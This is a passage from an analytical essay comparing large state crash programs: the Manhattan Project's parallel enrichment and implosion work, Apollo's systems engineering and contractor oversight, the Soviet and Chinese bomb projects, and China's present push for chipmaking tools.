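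In November the project's leaders decided to skip pilot plants, the small versions that manufacturers normally use to find faults. This caused problems at Y-12, where the first tanks leaked and shifted out of line when they started up in late 1943. Welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut the first group down that December, and the first four groups did not run together until April 1944, four months late. At K-25, crews began the enormous main building in September 1943, before anyone could make a usable barrier to go inside it.

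The plutonium program was a partial exception. At DuPont's urging, the project built a small reactor and chemical plant at Oak Ridge, which began producing plutonium in November 1943. The pilot plant showed, in time to change the plan, that one of the chemical steps intended for Hanford would not work. The plant and the laboratory around it cost $27 million, about 1 percent of the total. A similar plant would probably have caught some of the faults at Y-12, although waiting for its results might have taken longer than the four months that Y-12 lost.

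### Combining the uranium methods

By the spring of 1944 neither large uranium plant looked able to supply a bomb, because Y-12 was unreliable and K-25 still had no good barrier. In late April Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy on thermal diffusion. Abelson put a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one, where the lighter isotope tended to collect near the hot wall and rise. Advisers had passed over this method in 1940 and again in 1942. It could not have produced bomb material soon enough on its own, but Oppenheimer pointed out that it could produce slightly enriched uranium for Y-12 to enrich further.

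Groves gave H. K. Ferguson 90 days to get a plant running with 2,142 of these columns, about 21 copies of Abelson's. The plant used steam from the power station at K-25. By then Union Carbide was also making progress with K-25, and in the spring of 1945 the three plants became stages in one process. Uranium went from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion and then to Y-12, which enriched it to bomb grade.

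Earlier writers on parallel approaches described a race in which managers wait for more information and then choose a winner. Lenfle thinks they missed what else the project's leaders did in 1944, when they added a method they had rejected, moved people between methods and combined rival methods. They could combine them because every enrichment plant produced uranium with a higher share of uranium-235, so one plant's output could feed the next. The uranium and plutonium programs had no such connection, and the project had to carry both to the end.

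The Department of Energy's account suggests that the change was more gradual and difficult than Lenfle implies. Groves had already decided in late summer 1943 that K-25 would only partly enrich its uranium and that Y-12 would finish the enrichment. Y-12 needed extensive redesign to handle K-25's weaker product, although Lenfle says the plants could be combined without modifying production.

The third method, thermal diffusion, was available in 1944 because the Navy had kept working on it separately, with its own money and its own interest in submarine engines. Roosevelt had told the Army to keep the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves did not know how far Abelson had got. Centralizing atomic research more thoroughly in 1942 would probably have ended the Navy's work.

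### The plutonium crisis of 1944

At Los Alamos, most of the early effort went into a gun-type plutonium bomb. A gun that worked with plutonium would need only minor changes to work with uranium. Oppenheimer gave implosion to a small group as a backup. The group made slow progress until late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a faster, more violent implosion would be more symmetrical and would need less plutonium.

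The laboratory had been testing tiny samples of plutonium made in a particle accelerator. In April 1944 it received the first plutonium from the Oak Ridge pilot reactor, and this fissioned spontaneously at five times the rate of the earlier samples. In a reactor, some plutonium absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which is much more likely to fission spontaneously. In a gun-type bomb, the neutrons from these fissions would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. Glenn Seaborg, whose team discovered plutonium, had warned of this, but the laboratory could not measure how bad the problem was until it had reactor-made plutonium.

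Measurements continued until July, but the results did not improve. On July 17 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. Hanford's first reactor was almost complete, so they would soon have plutonium but no bomb design to use it in. They also had too little uranium for the uranium gun.

Oppenheimer wrote to Groves the next day that, since the results were new and might be wrong, the laboratory should close the gun work so that it could restart within a month without losing more than a month. Meanwhile, he reorganized Los Alamos around implosion in about two weeks. One new division worked on the bomb's design and another on its explosives, and several committees coordinated them.

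The inward push had to be almost perfectly even, or the plutonium would squirt out instead of compressing. This required specially shaped explosive charges, detonators that fired together, and a device at the center to release neutrons at the right instant. According to *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019), the experiments were difficult because there was little theory to guide them, the measuring instruments were inadequate, and no organization existed to run them. The laboratory studied each question with several overlapping methods and fixed the design around the end of February 1945. Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce plutonium for a full test. The test device exploded on July 16, 1945, with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

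The backup was valuable because work on it began before it was needed. If the laboratory had worked only on gun designs until July 1944, it would have had to start implosion from nothing with a year to go. Even after the implosion test, the project put speed ahead of using its materials efficiently. According to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium from the finished gun bomb to make several implosion bombs, but Groves refused because it would take too long.

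### An industrial project

Oak Ridge received 63 percent of the Manhattan Project's money and Hanford 21 percent. Los Alamos, where popular histories concentrate, received 4 percent. About 73 percent of all spending went on what the project's financial accounts call "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-time costs, and the rest went on operations. Brookings divides the total spent up to August 1945 by the four bombs built or nearly built, and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. That average is not very informative, since most of the money bought factories that could go on to make more bombs.

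Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". But some claims about the project's industrial size are exaggerated. The Department of Energy's history repeats the common claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the country's electricity. Wellerstein cites generation records, found by the physicist Cameron Reed, that put the share at about 0.9 percent.

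The size of the workforce followed the construction schedule. About 485,000 people worked on the project in total, nearly four times the peak workforce of 125,310, mainly because workers kept leaving and had to be replaced. Wellerstein found that construction at Hanford lost an average of 20 percent of its workers every month. Three people quit for each one the company fired. Illness was the most common reason for quitting, at 26 percent of resignations, while 2 percent complained about wages. At Oak Ridge, monthly turnover was 17 percent among construction workers and 6.6 percent among plant operators. Many of the operators at Y-12 were young women from local high schools, who each watched two control panels without knowing what the panels controlled.

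### Where the speed came from

Roosevelt approved the full program on December 28, 1942, and the first bomb exploded about 30 months later. Bush had told him that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, a forecast that was about two weeks too early. Bush had itemized only $500 million of the cost, about a quarter of the final total.

Physics known before the project began explains part of this. By 1940 scientists in several countries understood fission and the possibility of a chain reaction, and had a short list of ways to separate uranium isotopes. Groves was therefore choosing among methods that had some theoretical support. But Germany had the same physics and never came close to a bomb. Wellerstein argues that this was mainly because Germany never turned its laboratory work into an industrial program.

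Wartime powers also help explain the project's success. The government took land under a 1942 war powers act, and the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* reports that some residents had only 30 days to leave. Priority ratings let the project get materials ahead of other buyers. DuPont expected the job to fail but took it for a dollar because the country was at war. In *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, Lenfle and Loch (2017) concede that the same methods may not repeat some of the period's successes, since fewer interested parties had to agree when a project served a national priority. They still think some techniques, such as keeping plans flexible under uncertainty, would help today.

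The best evidence that organization mattered comes from the summer of 1942. Decisions came much faster once Groves took over from Marshall, although the war and the physics were the same. This is only suggestive, because Groves also received higher priority and clearer authority. The other evidence is from 1944, when two people who could see the whole project were able to add a uranium plant and reorganize a laboratory within months. Agreeing on either might have taken longer under a looser arrangement.

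My guess is that the willingness to fund several methods at once mattered most, and that good management mattered mainly because it used the resulting options well. The project spent about half a billion dollars on each of two uranium plants and most of another half billion on plutonium, although one successful method would have been enough for a bomb. A peacetime government that copied Groves's short chain of command without that budget, or without priority over other buyers, would probably be leaving out the more important part.

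## Apollo: systems engineering and control of contractors

When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, engineers already understood most of the science, whereas the builders of the atomic bomb had not known which of their methods would work. Max Faget, who led engineering at NASA's spacecraft center in Houston, recalled in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999) that "we knew what had to be done", although nobody had worked out how to do it in ten years. The difficulty was getting millions of parts from thousands of companies to work together in a machine that the crew could not repair in flight.

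The Saturn V rocket had three stages, which burned and dropped away in turn. The Apollo spacecraft sat on top, with a command module for the crew, a service module for the engine and supplies, and a lunar module for landing. Boeing built the first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. North American also built the command and service modules, and Grumman built the lunar module. Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* puts the total at 20,000 contractors.

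### The arithmetic of reliability

If a machine needs every one of its *n* parts, and the parts fail independently, the chance that it works is the product of the chances that each part works:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

A machine with 1,000 essential parts, each 99.9 percent reliable, would work about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1,000). For it to work 90 percent of the time, each part could fail only about once in 9,500 uses. With a million essential parts, the same reliability would require each part to fail only about once in 9.5 million uses.

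Robert Lusser, a German missile engineer, worked for a time in Huntsville, Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2 program and later ran NASA's rocket center there. According to *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015), Lusser used this formula to predict that Apollo would fail, and went back to Germany.

The formula assumes that no part has a backup. Suppose engineers install two of each part and either one is enough. Both then fail together only once in a million uses, and a machine with 1,000 such pairs works 99.9 percent of the time. NASA took this approach, and in *What Made Apollo a Success?* Low gives the design rule as building simply and then doubling up. The spacecraft carried three fuel cells, for example, and any one of them could have brought it home. As with parallel approaches, the benefit is smaller if the parts share a fault, such as a design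 error.

Low, who managed the spacecraft program, thought testing was the biggest reason the spacecraft were reliable. Technicians shook, heated and cooled components that were otherwise ready to install. Of these, 5 percent failed the vibration test and 10.3 percent failed the temperature test. The first five crewed flights still had between 8 and 38 faults each, but all five met their objectives.

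### Methods from Air Force missiles

Systems engineering means managing a complex machine as a whole by controlling its requirements, its tests and the interfaces between its parts. Johnson's history of the Air Force's Atlas missile shows why this matters. Convair, the company building Atlas, had been working on it since 1946. In the mid-1950s the Air Force hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to oversee the entire design. Working with other scientists, the firm found a nose cone shape that cut the cone's weight from 7,000 pounds to about 3,500. The lighter nose cone needed less fuel and structure beneath it, so the missile's weight fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and the number of engines from five to three.

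Bernard Schriever, the general in charge, had considered copying the Manhattan Project's organization but decided that missiles were too complicated for it. He kept concurrency and reduced the number of offices that could delay him. Building the test facilities had required 38 approvals, but from November 1955 a single committee in the Defense Department made all the decisions on ballistic missiles.

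This made development fast, but some of the missiles failed more than half the time, and by 1959 Congress was complaining about the failures and the cost. Engineers responded with stricter tests, inspections and control of design changes. Managers required cost and schedule estimates for each change. Johnson writes that the resulting products were still expensive but more reliable, and their cost was predictable.

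### Webb, Mueller and Phillips

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, handled the politics. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, Webb and other officials spent six months a year justifying the budget to the White House budget office and Congress. Groves had hidden his spending from most of Congress, but Webb had to win public approval for a larger sum every year until the mid-1960s.

George Mueller took over human spaceflight in September 1963. He came from a company that had grown out of Ramo-Wooldridge's missile work, and he brought its methods with him. The NASA centers were used to running their own projects. Mueller set up a program office in Washington with five divisions (program control, systems engineering, testing, reliability, and flight operations) and had each center create a matching set. A testing manager in Huntsville could then deal directly with the testing manager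 in Washington.

Mueller recruited Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile, to direct Apollo. Phillips made contractors pass a series of formal reviews:

1. A preliminary design review compared the general design with NASA's requirements.
2. A critical design review checked the detailed drawings before manufacturing.
3. An inspection compared the first finished article with its drawings.
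4. A flight readiness review checked the hardware, crew and ground teams before launch.

Useful reviews required reviewers with technical expertise. The Air Force had few technical officers, so it hired Ramo-Wooldridge. NASA had von Braun's laboratories, where several thousand people had built rockets for the Army. The laboratories themselves built the first stage of an earlier rocket, the Saturn I. *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974) describes how von Braun moved the center into a mainly managerial role when the Saturn V proved too big to build in-house. He still insisted that the laboratories keep some hands-on projects, so that their engineers could evaluate proposals and earn the respect of the contractors' staff. He called this the "dirty hands" philosophy.

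### Interfaces

An interface is the boundary between two parts, such as a plug, a bolt pattern or the order in which two computers send signals. Engineers wrote an interface control document for each interface, which fixed what each side had to provide. Committees settled the details, with members from every organization involved.

NASA also kept the interfaces simple. Only about 100 wires connected the Saturn V to the spacecraft. Low wrote that one person could therefore understand the whole connection and the effect of a change on either side. He guessed that with ten times as many wires, the job would have taken a hundred or even a thousand times as many people.

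Europe's rocket program had much more trouble with interfaces. In the 1960s Britain built the first stage of the Europa rocket, France the second and West Germany the third. The joint organization's staff could not sign contracts or direct the technical work, and member governments restricted the data they shared. When the German and Italian sections were first joined, their connecting rings had different diameters. The British stage worked in its own tests, but every flight that combined stages failed. Johnson attributes all but one of those failures to interface problems. The Europeans also had less experience than the Americans, so management does not explain the whole difference. But the European Space Agency, which replaced the failed organization, borrowed heavily from NASA's methods and did much better.

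### All-up testing

Rocket engineers usually tested one new stage at a time. They flew a working first stage with dummy stages on top, then added a working second stage once the first had succeeded. Every test used up a rocket. On September 28, 1963, officials told Mueller that NASA would miss Kennedy's deadline and might land on the Moon in late 1971, according to *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* (2015). A month later, Mueller ordered that the first Saturn V fly with all three stages working and a real spacecraft on top. The Air Force had already tested Minuteman this way.

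Von Braun's team thought it was reckless to fly several new stages together. In *Saturn the Giant*, von Braun explained that experienced rocket engineers had learned to make only one major change between flights. If something broke, the cause would be harder to find, and a first-stage failure would also destroy two expensive upper stages before they had been tested.

Mueller replied that flights with dummy stages were less informative than they seemed. A dummy filled with water is shorter than a real stage filled with liquid hydrogen, which is much less dense, so the rocket has a different shape and bends differently. Testing one stage at a time also took at least three successful flights to try all three stages, while an all-up test could try them in a single flight if each stage worked. All-up testing made sense only if each stage was already likely to work, so it relied on extensive ground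 testing.

The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, defects that had not shown up on the first caused serious failures in the engines and in the section holding the spacecraft. Engineers fixed the defects with the help of more ground tests, and the third Saturn V carried astronauts around the Moon that December. According to a historical note published with *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), the all-up decision saved at least several months. The landing came more than two years ahead of the 1963 forecast, but other decisions contributed to that.

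### The review of North American Aviation

By 1965 North American Aviation, the prime contractor for the Saturn V's second stage and for the command and service modules, was late and over budget on both. *Time* reported that the company ran $250 million over budget in one year, until NASA forced it to cut 3,000 employees the agency considered unnecessary.

Phillips led a team that examined the two programs and the company's management. On December 19, 1965, he sent the findings to the company's president, J. Leland Atwood, and wrote in an accompanying letter that he was not satisfied with either program. Phillips later testified that NASA had considered taking away part of the company's work, according to Time's *Space Blind Spot*. NASA left the work with the company, probably because a new contractor would have needed years to catch up.

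Thirteen months after the letter, a fire in a North American command module killed three astronauts on the launch pad. A Senate committee investigating the fire called Phillips's review professional and thorough. But NASA notes that Webb apparently did not know the report existed, and Congress did not know either. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says the report had little direct bearing on the fire, so following its recommendations might not have prevented the accident. The review does show the limits of NASA's oversight. The agency could identify a contractor's faults in detail, but it could not quickly replace the contractor, and the findings apparently did not reach Webb, who was best placed to put pressure on the company.

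### Controlling changes

Configuration control means that a central board must review and approve any change to a design before it is made. Low reasoned that any change, however small, makes earlier tests less useful, because those tests were of a different machine. A change can also affect parts that its designer never considered.

From June 1967 to July 1969 the spacecraft's board met 90 times and considered 1,697 changes. It approved 1,341 and rejected 356, or 21 percent. The proposed changes ranged from a new hatch after the fire to a small piece of plastic inside an astronaut's ballpoint pen. The board included NASA's technical directors and the contractors' program managers, but Low, as chairman, made the final decision. Smaller panels handled minor changes.

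The system was stricter than the rejection rate suggests, because reviewers dropped many proposals before they reached the board. Low later wrote that he would change few, if any, of the decisions. He was judging his own work, but the spacecraft landed on the Moon at the end of those two years.

### Cost and economic effects

According to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), Apollo cost at least $19.4 billion, and NASA's total budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4 percent of federal spending. Contractors did most of the work. The number of people they employed on NASA projects grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300.

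Supporters of new "moonshots" often say that Apollo paid for itself through spin-offs, meaning uses of its technology elsewhere in the economy. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, the published version of the 2023 draft, tested part of this claim. Simply comparing places that received NASA money with places that did not would be misleading, because NASA chose capable firms that might have grown anyway. The two economists used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to get around this:

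1. They read declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a space program needed, without relying on NASA's own choices.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialized in those technologies.
3. They compared manufacturing in those industries and counties with manufacturing elsewhere, before and after the space race began, using data from 1947 to 1992.

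The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the space race, which makes the comparison more credible. Afterward, employment and output in the space industries grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to the others. But Kantor and Whalley's *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. The space firms got bigger without becoming much more productive, and the effects were not much larger decades later.

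They also calculated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending, and got about 0.3. Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes* compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The exact number deserves some caution because the 2023 draft put it at 1.6. Even in that draft, the two economists judged that NASA's spending raised output no more than ordinary government spending did, so both versions gave only weak support for unusually large spin-offs.

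The study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties, so it leaves out research at universities and NASA's own centers. It would also miss gains that spread nationwide or abroad, possibly including some of the benefit from NASA's purchases of early microchips. Still, its results differ from those for the OSRD, whose research preceded decades of extra patenting nearby. Patents and output are different measures, so both findings can be right. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. If so, a government should decide whether a project like Apollo is worth its cost mainly by how much it values the goal.

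The magazine *Science* suggested in 1968 that the most valuable spin-off might be better knowledge of how to run large organizations. Europe's later success in space gives this some support, although the benefits of such knowledge would not show up in a study of manufacturing output.

### NASA's current Moon program

NASA's current program, Artemis, sent astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 but has not landed any. Artemis III will now test docking with a lander in Earth orbit, much as Apollo 9 did in 1969. It is due in 2027, but as of October it had no firm launch date (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026). NASA hopes to land in 2028. SpaceX and Blue Origin are each developing a lander. NASA will wait for test results before choosing between them (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). Apollo had only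 one lander design, which NASA paid Grumman to build under close supervision. Having two gives NASA some protection if one company falls behind, which it lacked with North American in 1965.

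## Catching up with a rival: the Soviet and Chinese bomb projects

A catch-up project tries to reproduce something a rival has already built, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo each aimed at something nobody had done before. Scientists on a catch-up project know the goal is possible and can ignore methods the rival tried and dropped. They can also check their work against designs that the rival has published or that spies have stolen. The deadline usually comes from fear of what the rival will do while it is ahead.

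Knowing that a method works should reduce the need for parallel approaches. If a rival's success raises one method's chance of working from 50 to 90 percent, using that method alone is slightly more likely to succeed than trying three independent methods at 50 percent each. Adding a second independent method at 90 percent raises the overall chance by only nine percentage points. The Soviet Union still pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium, as the Americans had, and it turned out to need the backup.

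### From a small laboratory to a crash program

Soviet physicists were working on the theory of a bomb before the Manhattan Project began. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that the critical mass would be about 10 kilograms. That October a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report with almost the same answer, 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms). The Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* describes the two physicists' work, drawing on archives that opened after Holloway published *Stalin and the Bomb*, the first full history of the Soviet project.

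The Soviet government did nothing with the report for nearly a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a modest research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. Holloway estimates that the project had no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people to expand the main laboratory.

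On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria to build a bomb as fast as possible. Two of its nine members were scientists. A new directorate managed the plants, and Kurchatov advised on all the science, a broader job than anyone held in the Manhattan Project. In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, even though the war had just killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the western part of the country.

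### Uranium, prison labor and closed cities

Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved. Holloway presents this as the size of the project in that year, two years after the first test, though some accounts treat it as a running total of everyone who ever took part. About half were prospecting for or mining uranium. Another 200,000 or so worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the production plants.

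Getting uranium took so many people because in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find any. Groves had tried to buy up the world's supply, and that December he claimed to control about 90 percent of it. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor, started up in December 1946. That year the Soviets found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and most of their early uranium came from Eastern Europe. Uranium was more common than Groves had thought, but few people had ever looked for it.

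Prisoners did much of the building, including at the Urals plutonium site that Medvedev describes. This was brutal, but because prisoners could not quit, it solved the turnover problem that Groves never overcame. The secret police also ran prison design bureaus staffed by arrested engineers. These mattered more for aircraft and rockets than for the bomb, whose leading scientists, including Kurchatov and Khariton, were not prisoners.

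Soviet bomb scientists lived under heavy restrictions. The government put its weapons laboratory and main plants in closed cities, which did not appear on maps and which outsiders needed permission to enter. Khariton directed the scientific work at the laboratory, in Sarov, from 1946 to 1992, but the public did not learn of his role until the 1980s.

Kurchatov had first promised a bomb by 1947. However, the first plutonium production reactor had to shut down for a long period, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The Soviets exploded a plutonium bomb on August 29, 1949, which American officials thought was shockingly fast, though Soviet officials knew it was two years late. If the Soviets had relied on uranium enrichment alone because it had worked in Tennessee, their first bomb would have taken at least two years longer.

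### How much time espionage saved

The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Fuchs described the implosion bomb in detail and reported that plutonium made in a reactor fissions spontaneously, the discovery that had ended American work on a gun-type plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, so they could not yet have discovered this themselves. They skipped the gun design and built a close copy of the American implosion bomb. Khariton told Holloway that they copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

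Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues where his information came from. He suggested promising lines of research at seminars, and they did their own experiments, which also checked whether the intelligence was true. Many assumed that another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems, or that Kurchatov had remarkable intuition.

Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, says that without espionage the Soviets would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that espionage saved them about two years. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, and the scientists angrily published the records in reply. The scientists agreed that intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but said it had left them many questions to answer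 themselves.

Espionage seems more likely to have saved the Soviet project two years than three. The uranium supply and problems with the reactor strongly influenced the date of the first test, and spies could do little about either. Without Klaus Fuchs's information, Soviet scientists could have worked on implosion while they waited for plutonium.

The hydrogen bomb offers a better test, because only one of two Soviet groups received the intelligence. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb as they had stood in 1946. Soviet officials gave this material to Zeldovich's group but withheld it from a second group, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 with a yield of about 400 kilotons. The American idea that Fuchs had described turned out to be a dead end. Intelligence about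 the atomic bomb had been valuable because the Americans had already found their own mistakes, which they had not yet done for the hydrogen bomb in 1946.

Public news of American plans may have mattered more than the secrets. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until President Truman announced the American program at the start of 1950. Beria then immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them that February.

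### Whether fear helped the science

Beria kept a representative in each plant to watch the director. One of these officials told Khariton over dinner how many letters he received denouncing Khariton, and added that he believed none of them. A story went around that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, and afterward used the same list to hand out medals. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows what the scientists believed was at stake.

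Beria usually left useful scientists alone. When the physicist Lev Altshuler got into trouble for defending genetics, which Stalin's government had suppressed, Khariton said the laboratory needed him, and Altshuler stayed. One personnel report complained that Khariton paid too much attention to people's professional qualifications and too little to their politics. Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy" in the Soviet Union.

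Most of the scientists also had their own reasons to work hard. They thought the country needed a bomb to defend itself, and Carnegie Quarterly reports that they welcomed the chance to prove the worth of Soviet science. Some people declined to join, as Sakharov did at least twice, but saying publicly that the work was wrong would have been dangerous.

Coercion seems to have done harm where it did reach the experts. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two scientists on the Special Committee, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score. By mid-1946 Kapitsa was out of the project. In 1949, when the country was short of uranium, the secret police arrested geologists on charges that included hiding mineral deposits during the search for uranium in Siberia. They received sentences of 10 to 25 years, and in 1954 the authorities dropped the case for lack of evidence.

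Coercion probably sped up the mining and construction, but the physics seems to have gone well largely because Beria relaxed the usual political controls on the scientists.

### Soviet help for China, and its withdrawal

Mao Zedong authorized a Chinese bomb in January 1955, and the Nuclear Museum attributes the decision largely to American nuclear threats. China later named its combined nuclear, missile and space effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite". Unlike the Soviet Union in 1945, China began with few trained physicists and almost no suitable industry, but it was allied with the Soviets, who had already built the bomb.

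In *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012), Shen and Xia draw on Chinese and Russian archives to argue that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped China's nuclear program because he was fighting rivals at home and wanted Mao's support. At first he offered only civilian nuclear technology. Mao backed him after another power struggle in June 1957, and that October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete atomic industry. The agreement covered enrichment equipment, missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints.

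The Soviet Union gave China extensive but deliberately outdated help. In late 1957, two trains with a total of 60 cars brought R-2 missiles, an improved V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired. Soviet weapons scientists could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and each could cover only their own part of it.

Relations soured in 1958, when China shelled an island held by Taiwan and didn't warn Moscow first. China also captured an American missile, was slow to hand it over to the Soviets, and delivered it with the heat-seeking sensor missing. The Soviets had already loaded the teaching model onto guarded railcars, but they never received the order to send it. In June 1959 Khrushchev formally suspended the offer, and by late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. Only nine of 30 planned nuclear projects were complete, and nine others had to shut down for lack of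 equipment and materials.

China code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter, June 1959. Premier Zhou Enlai allowed eight years to develop it. The bomb exploded on October 16, 1964, a little over five years after the letter.

Historians weigh the Soviet contribution differently. According to a Publishers Weekly summary, *China Builds the Bomb*, John Lewis and Xue Litai's 1988 history, calls the early Soviet role critical but says the Chinese did most of the work without foreign help. Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. Both accounts can be true, since the Soviets supplied the training and the outline of an industry, which the Chinese had to finish. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the Soviet withdrawal a blunder because it came too late to stop the bomb and left Moscow with no leverage.

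### Nie Rongzhen and the limits of protection

Nie Rongzhen, an army marshal, negotiated the 1957 agreement and then ran the commission in charge of military science until 1970. Under government guidelines of July 1958, officials were to concentrate people, materials and money on nuclear weapons and let other projects "take second place" (quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*). Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) traces how the military gained a powerful role in China's economic and institutional development, from these weapons to the information age.

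The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, the 1958 to 1962 campaign to industrialize rapidly, was the first test of this priority. At least 30 million people starved. According to *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026), the government continued to fund the weapons program lavishly. Wei Shijie, a physicist who joined in 1964, recalled salaries several times higher than those of physicists elsewhere, and access to rationed liquor at a remote base in Qinghai.

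Political protection was much less reliable. The Cultural Revolution, a campaign against Mao's supposed enemies that began in 1966, eventually reached the nuclear bases. Zhao writes that about 80 percent of their managers and 90 percent of their senior and mid-level scientists and technicians were persecuted as a result between 1969 and 1971. Wu Jilin, the director of the main base, and Yao Tongbin, a leading missile engineer, died in the violence. Zhou intervened to protect others.

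China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, before the worst of this, and launched a satellite in 1970, in the middle of it. The protection looks better than it was because it lasted long enough for the most famous successes.

### Speed, cost and lives

| | United States | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build a bomb | December 1942 | August 1945 | January 1955 |
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1964 |
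| Years from decision to test | 2.5 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | June 1967 |
| Years from first atomic test to hydrogen bomb | 7.3 | 6.2 | 2.7 |

The Soviet Union and China were not faster than the Americans at building an atomic bomb, even though they knew it could work. Building an industry took most of the time, and the Americans started with a much larger one. The start date given for China is also early, since a serious weapons effort began only around 1957. China was faster than the Americans at moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. It did so in under three years, without Soviet experts, because by then it had the plants and trained people and knew that others had succeeded.

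Nobody has a reliable figure for either project's cost as a share of the economy. The Soviet Union used forced labor on a huge scale, which makes any ruble total hard to interpret, and outside estimates for China vary too widely to be useful. Both countries were far poorer than the United States, so their projects probably took a larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did. In China, nuclear weapons reportedly took more than half of all military research spending between 1965 and 1979.

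The harm to people is even harder to compare. The Soviet project sickened and killed prisoners and uranium miners, and its Mayak plant contaminated the surrounding region. In China, soldiers who supported the nuclear tests never learned of the radiation risks. A Japanese professor, Takada Jun, estimated that fallout from the tests killed at least 190,000 people. Zhao thinks this is probably much too high, because newer research by the physicist Hui Zhang puts the largest explosions at 2,000 meters or more above the ground, where they would have thrown up far less radioactive soil. The Chinese government was also paying for the bomb project while people starved in the famine, though the project did not cause the famine.

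### China's whole-nation system today

Chinese leaders use the term "whole-nation system" for concentrating ministries, companies and laboratories on one national goal, and they present the Two Bombs, One Satellite program as its model. Its main target now is advanced chips, which AI needs in large numbers.

The hardest machine to copy uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it, some of them working under false names. Huawei, the electronics company, coordinates thousands of engineers at firms and state institutes, and their teams do not know what the others are doing.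 About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while cameras film their desks.

The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. It was many times larger than ASML's machine, and the builders struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

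China has moved further with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which make less advanced chips. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered its first five machines of an advanced DUV type, and factories began testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's output of five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130.

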